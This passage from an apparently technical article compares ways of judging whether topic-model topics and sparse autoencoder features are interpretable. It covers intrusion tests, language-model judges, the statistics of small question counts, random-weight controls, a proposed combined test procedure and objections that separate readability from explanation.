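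BERTopic did much better in another recent test. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and asked philosophy students to find intruders. They measured coherence with C_V, a measure related to NPMI that compares the words' co-occurrence patterns in longer windows.

| Model | Coherence (C_V) | Intruder found |
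|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 | 69% |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 | 90% |

Top2Vec, another clustering method, had the highest coherence of the six models and the lowest score in the human test. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest human score. BERTopic's intruders may have been easier to spot because their meanings were further from those of the topic words, but adjusting for this didn't change the order. The two studies used different texts, so both results can hold. Together they suggest that a model can have readable word lists and still assign documents badly, which is a good reason to test both the lists and the assignments.

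Prouteau and colleagues also tested whether topics are distinct from one another. They chose pairs of topics with similar meanings, showed students eight words, and asked whether the words came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best on this test. Topics can therefore be distinct from one another without each being easy to recognise.

Language models can now replace some human judges. On most tasks in *ProxAnn*, the better models agreed with people at least as well as a randomly chosen person did, though Llama 3.1 8B did poorly. Ranking whole topics by quality was harder. On Wikipedia, rankings from Qwen 2.5 72B correlated at 0.48 with the human rankings, compared with 0.41 for a single person. On summaries of US congressional bills, the figures were only 0.22 and 0.09. Replacing several people with one language model loses information, because disagreement between people is often a sign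 that a topic covers too much.

Asking a language model to rate a word list is less reliable than giving it an intrusion test. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo did not reflect differences in how people interpreted topics. The model gave a topic about parsing close to the maximum score. Newer models may well do better, but of the two tasks, only the intrusion test has a right answer to check them against.

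The old scores are still used. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) reports NPMI and two similar scores alongside a language model's ratings and intrusion results, and acknowledges that the automatic scores match human judgement imperfectly. For topic models that follow changes over time, *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) found that the agreement between coherence and human judgement depended on the model and the collection, with a correlation of 0.007 for one model on scientific papers.

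### Intruders among passages

An SAE feature has no word distribution, so the word test doesn't apply to it directly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses passages instead. Each question has five passages of 32 tokens. Four contain tokens that activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth doesn't activate it at all. Markers highlight the activating tokens in those four and a similar number of random tokens in the fifth.

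Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. They also gave the task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Claude mostly scored lower than they did, so it doesn't seem to have relied on patterns too obscure for a person to see. But Paulo and Belrose had designed the test and knew a lot about SAEs, so other readers might do worse.

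Another test checked whether activation strength has a meaning. In this test, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found a weak passage among strong ones up to 51% of the time, but found a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If activations worked like topic proportions, both should be about equally easy to find. The result may partly reflect how the judge picks an intruder, since a passage that fits the feature especially well doesn't look like one.

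The highlighting makes the test very easy for some features. If a feature is active only on commas, four passages have a highlighted comma and the fifth has a highlighted word, so anyone would pass. The high score is correct because the feature is readable. But the feature isn't a topic, so its score doesn't show whether the network represents subjects.

### How many questions a feature needs

Paulo and Belrose judged some features on only eight questions. Suppose a judge gets five of the eight right. Someone who guesses at random, with a probability of 0.2 of being right each time, does at least this well with probability

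Σ_{j=5}^{8} C(8, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(8−j) = 0.0092 + 0.0011 + 0.0001 = 0.010,

where C(8, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of 8. For a single feature this is fairly convincing. But 50 meaningless features would give an average of 0.52 such scores, or about one false positive every two runs. Among 16,000 meaningless features there would be about 166, easily enough to fill a table of impressive examples.

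Eight questions also leave the feature's true score very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for five right out of eight runs from 24% to 91%, so the feature could be barely readable or almost perfectly clear. With 13 right out of 20, a similar percentage, the probability of scoring that well by guessing falls to about 0.000015.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. An odd word such as *taxis* can mislead all eight people who see the same six words, so their answers are not eight independent tests. Each question needs new passages or a new intruder for the score to describe the topic rather than one lucky or unlucky selection.

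### An application to proteins

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the passage test to Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures. The passages were stretches of amino acids with brief notes on their known functions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 40 questions on each of 141 features and got at least half right for 17 of them. These 17 scores weren't luck, since guessing would reach that level for only about one feature in 46,000.

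But the judge may have used very little biology. Jedryszek and Crook tested a simple rule based only on which amino acids the markers highlight. The rule answered 36.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 34.3% for the language model, and 16 of the 17 successful features also passed under the rule. The prompt probably contributed to the judge's reliance on amino acid identity by telling it to start there. To test whether a judge uses more than this, they recommend choosing intruders with the same highlighted amino acid as the other passages. For text, this would mean highlighting the same word in all five passages, so that the judge could identify the intruder only from the context.

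Limiting the length of the judge's answers can also make a good feature look meaningless. When Claude could write only 16 tokens per answer, it scored 17% on features that each responded to a single amino acid, slightly below chance. With 512 tokens, it scored 97% on the same features. The test therefore needs to include features that ought to pass, to check that the judge can recognize them.

Jedryszek and Crook separately asked Claude to describe each of the 17 features and compared the descriptions with databases. The claims about amino acids were all correct, but the databases supported the claims about their biological context in only 11 of the 16 testable cases. One feature was active on the histidine in 9 of the 23 occurrences of a known three-part motif. So a feature can have a recognisable pattern and still receive a wrong description.

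### Controls with random weights

Some readable features come from the text and not from anything the network has learned. Even a network with random weights maps repeated occurrences of the same word to similar vectors, which an SAE can pick out.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each network:

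| Version | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Trained | everything |
| All weights random | the architecture and the overall size of the weights |
| Random weights except for the word vectors | what the network had learned about individual words |
| Initial weights | the network's state before training |
| Trained, with new random vectors for every token | the trained layers, but no consistent identity for any word |

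A language model wrote a description of each feature. A second run of the model then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. In the larger networks, trained and random weights gave similar scores. Scores were close to chance in the version with new random vectors for every token. The test can therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but a high score doesn't show that training produced the structure. This agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues found for a GPT-2 with random weights.

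Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate the versions. Let p_t be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its strongest passages. The entropy −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t is zero for a feature that responds only to commas, and 3 for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if those layers combine different words that share a meaning, and stayed low in the random networks. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, though, because it was highest in the version with random vectors for every token, where the features had no clear meaning.

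Another control keeps the trained network but restricts the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or above. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. In a test of whether editing features changes specific facts in the output, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

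The name "random" is slightly misleading for these controls because a large part of each SAE still learns. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.8, a direction can turn by 37 degrees. Nevertheless, the results show that high scores on standard tests don't require freely learned directions. An experiment with artificial data showed that SAEs can also explain most of the variance without recovering most of the features. The data had 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

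Other results are more favourable to SAEs. *SAE-Audit* (2026) studied a language model's predictions about clinical trials and compared three sets of directions within the same trained network. One language model named each direction, and a second had to pick out the passages where that direction was active, using only its name.

| Directions | Passed the standard test | Passed a harder test |
|---|---|---|
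| SAE features | 46% | 25% |
| Individual neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

The random directions passed the standard test fairly often, and the harder test separated them from the SAE features much better. These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues, because SAE features can be far more readable than arbitrary directions in a trained network even though an SAE on an untrained network also finds readable features.

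### A complete test

These results suggest a procedure for comparing the latent structure of a neural model with that of a topic model:

1. Run the neural model on a collection of documents and fit LDA by Gibbs sampling to the same documents. Select about 200 neural features at random, not by how interesting they look, and use all the LDA topics.
2. Write passage questions in one format for both. For a feature, highlight the tokens that activate it. For a topic, choose passages in which it has a high proportion and highlight the words for which it has the highest responsibility. Take each intruder from the passages of another feature or topic, and match its length and, where possible, its highlighted words.
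3. Add SAE features from the same network with random weights, and random directions from the trained network. Include a few topics or features that are certain to pass and a few that are certain to fail.
4. Shuffle all the questions together and remove any sign of where they came from. Ask at least 20 questions per feature or topic, each with new passages. Have people answer a sample of them, and use a language model for the rest only if it agrees with the people.
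5. Run a simple rule on the same questions, such as choosing the passage without the most common highlighted word. If the rule does as well as the judges, the test has measured word identity.
6. For the topics and features that pass, write down what should happen to the output when each one becomes stronger or weaker. Then make the change and compare it with random changes of the same size.

The number of features needed in step 1 depends on the size of the gap one hopes to detect. If 65% of the features pass in the trained network and 55% in the random one, the ten-percentage-point gap is about one standard error with 50 features from each network. Reaching two standard errors takes about 190 from each.

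LDA provides a baseline for judging neural features. If people find the intruder 70% of the time for LDA topics and 65% for neural features, the features are nearly as readable as the topics of a model designed for the purpose. Without the baseline, the 65% could be due to difficult documents or careless judges. The same comparison would have measured the failure of the 2017 network for clinical notes, whose designers judged its word lists by eye.

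Step 6 is very different for the two models. In LDA, raising a topic's proportion makes its top words more probable, so the list that identifies a topic also describes its effect. For a neural feature, the passages show only where it is active, and its effect depends on all the later layers.

### Readability, usefulness and explanation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an internal state without explaining it. They mainly criticize a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into English and another turns the English back into an activation. Accurate reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. The objection also applies to labels for SAE features. A feature labelled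 "hospitals" might respond to formal reports, many of which are about hospitals, and the label would predict its activations well until the texts changed.

The reply is to intervene, as in step 6, which Šekrst and Geld regard as the best standard available. They describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers suppressed a feature labelled "Texas" and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer. A change in the output doesn't show whether a feature represents a belief, an instruction or a tendency to produce certain words. But reading a feature as a topic only requires knowing which words it makes more probable, and an intervention can establish that.

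Many readable features would probably fail such a test. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for SAE features that matched given concepts. Several agents found features that almost perfectly separated texts with the concept from texts without it, but very few of these features reliably steered the model's output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found almost no relationship (rank correlation −0.07) between an SAE's interpretability score and how much selecting its best features improved steering.

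Readable features may also be no better for prediction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task they chose the classifier that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set plus SAE-based ones. Adding the SAE-based methods slightly lowered average test accuracy. These methods gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They usually did worse than plain logistic regression on texts of a different kind from the training data.

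This is a serious objection to claims that SAEs find the "right" units for prediction, but accuracy isn't the only reason to want a readable feature. *SAE-Audit* found that making predictions through SAE features did not reduce accuracy. A person who can read the features can also remove any that shouldn't matter. In one of the tasks studied by Kantamneni and colleagues, a classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in English and then in other languages. One of its eight features was labeled "mentions of living rooms", and another concerned materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the other languages by 0.024. The benefit is modest, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could provide many of the same insights.

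A third objection is that word lists are the wrong standard for abstract features. Sarcasm, grief or a formal tone can run through texts that share few words. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, LDA and their version of LDA that uses SAE features both assigned a religious topic to Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America". LDA's other two topics were broad poetic themes, while the feature-based model had one on history and civic life and one on race and cultural identity. NPMI scores for words and for features aren't on the same scale, so they can't be used to judge which model did better.

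The passage test largely answers this objection because the judge doesn't need a word list or a name for what the passages have in common. Paulo and Belrose chose it partly for this reason, since they count a feature as readable if a person can tell where it will be active, even if they can't describe the pattern. But their 32-token passages are too short for some themes. A feature for dramatic irony might need a whole scene, so a better test would have people read full documents and apply their own label to new ones, as in *ProxAnn*.
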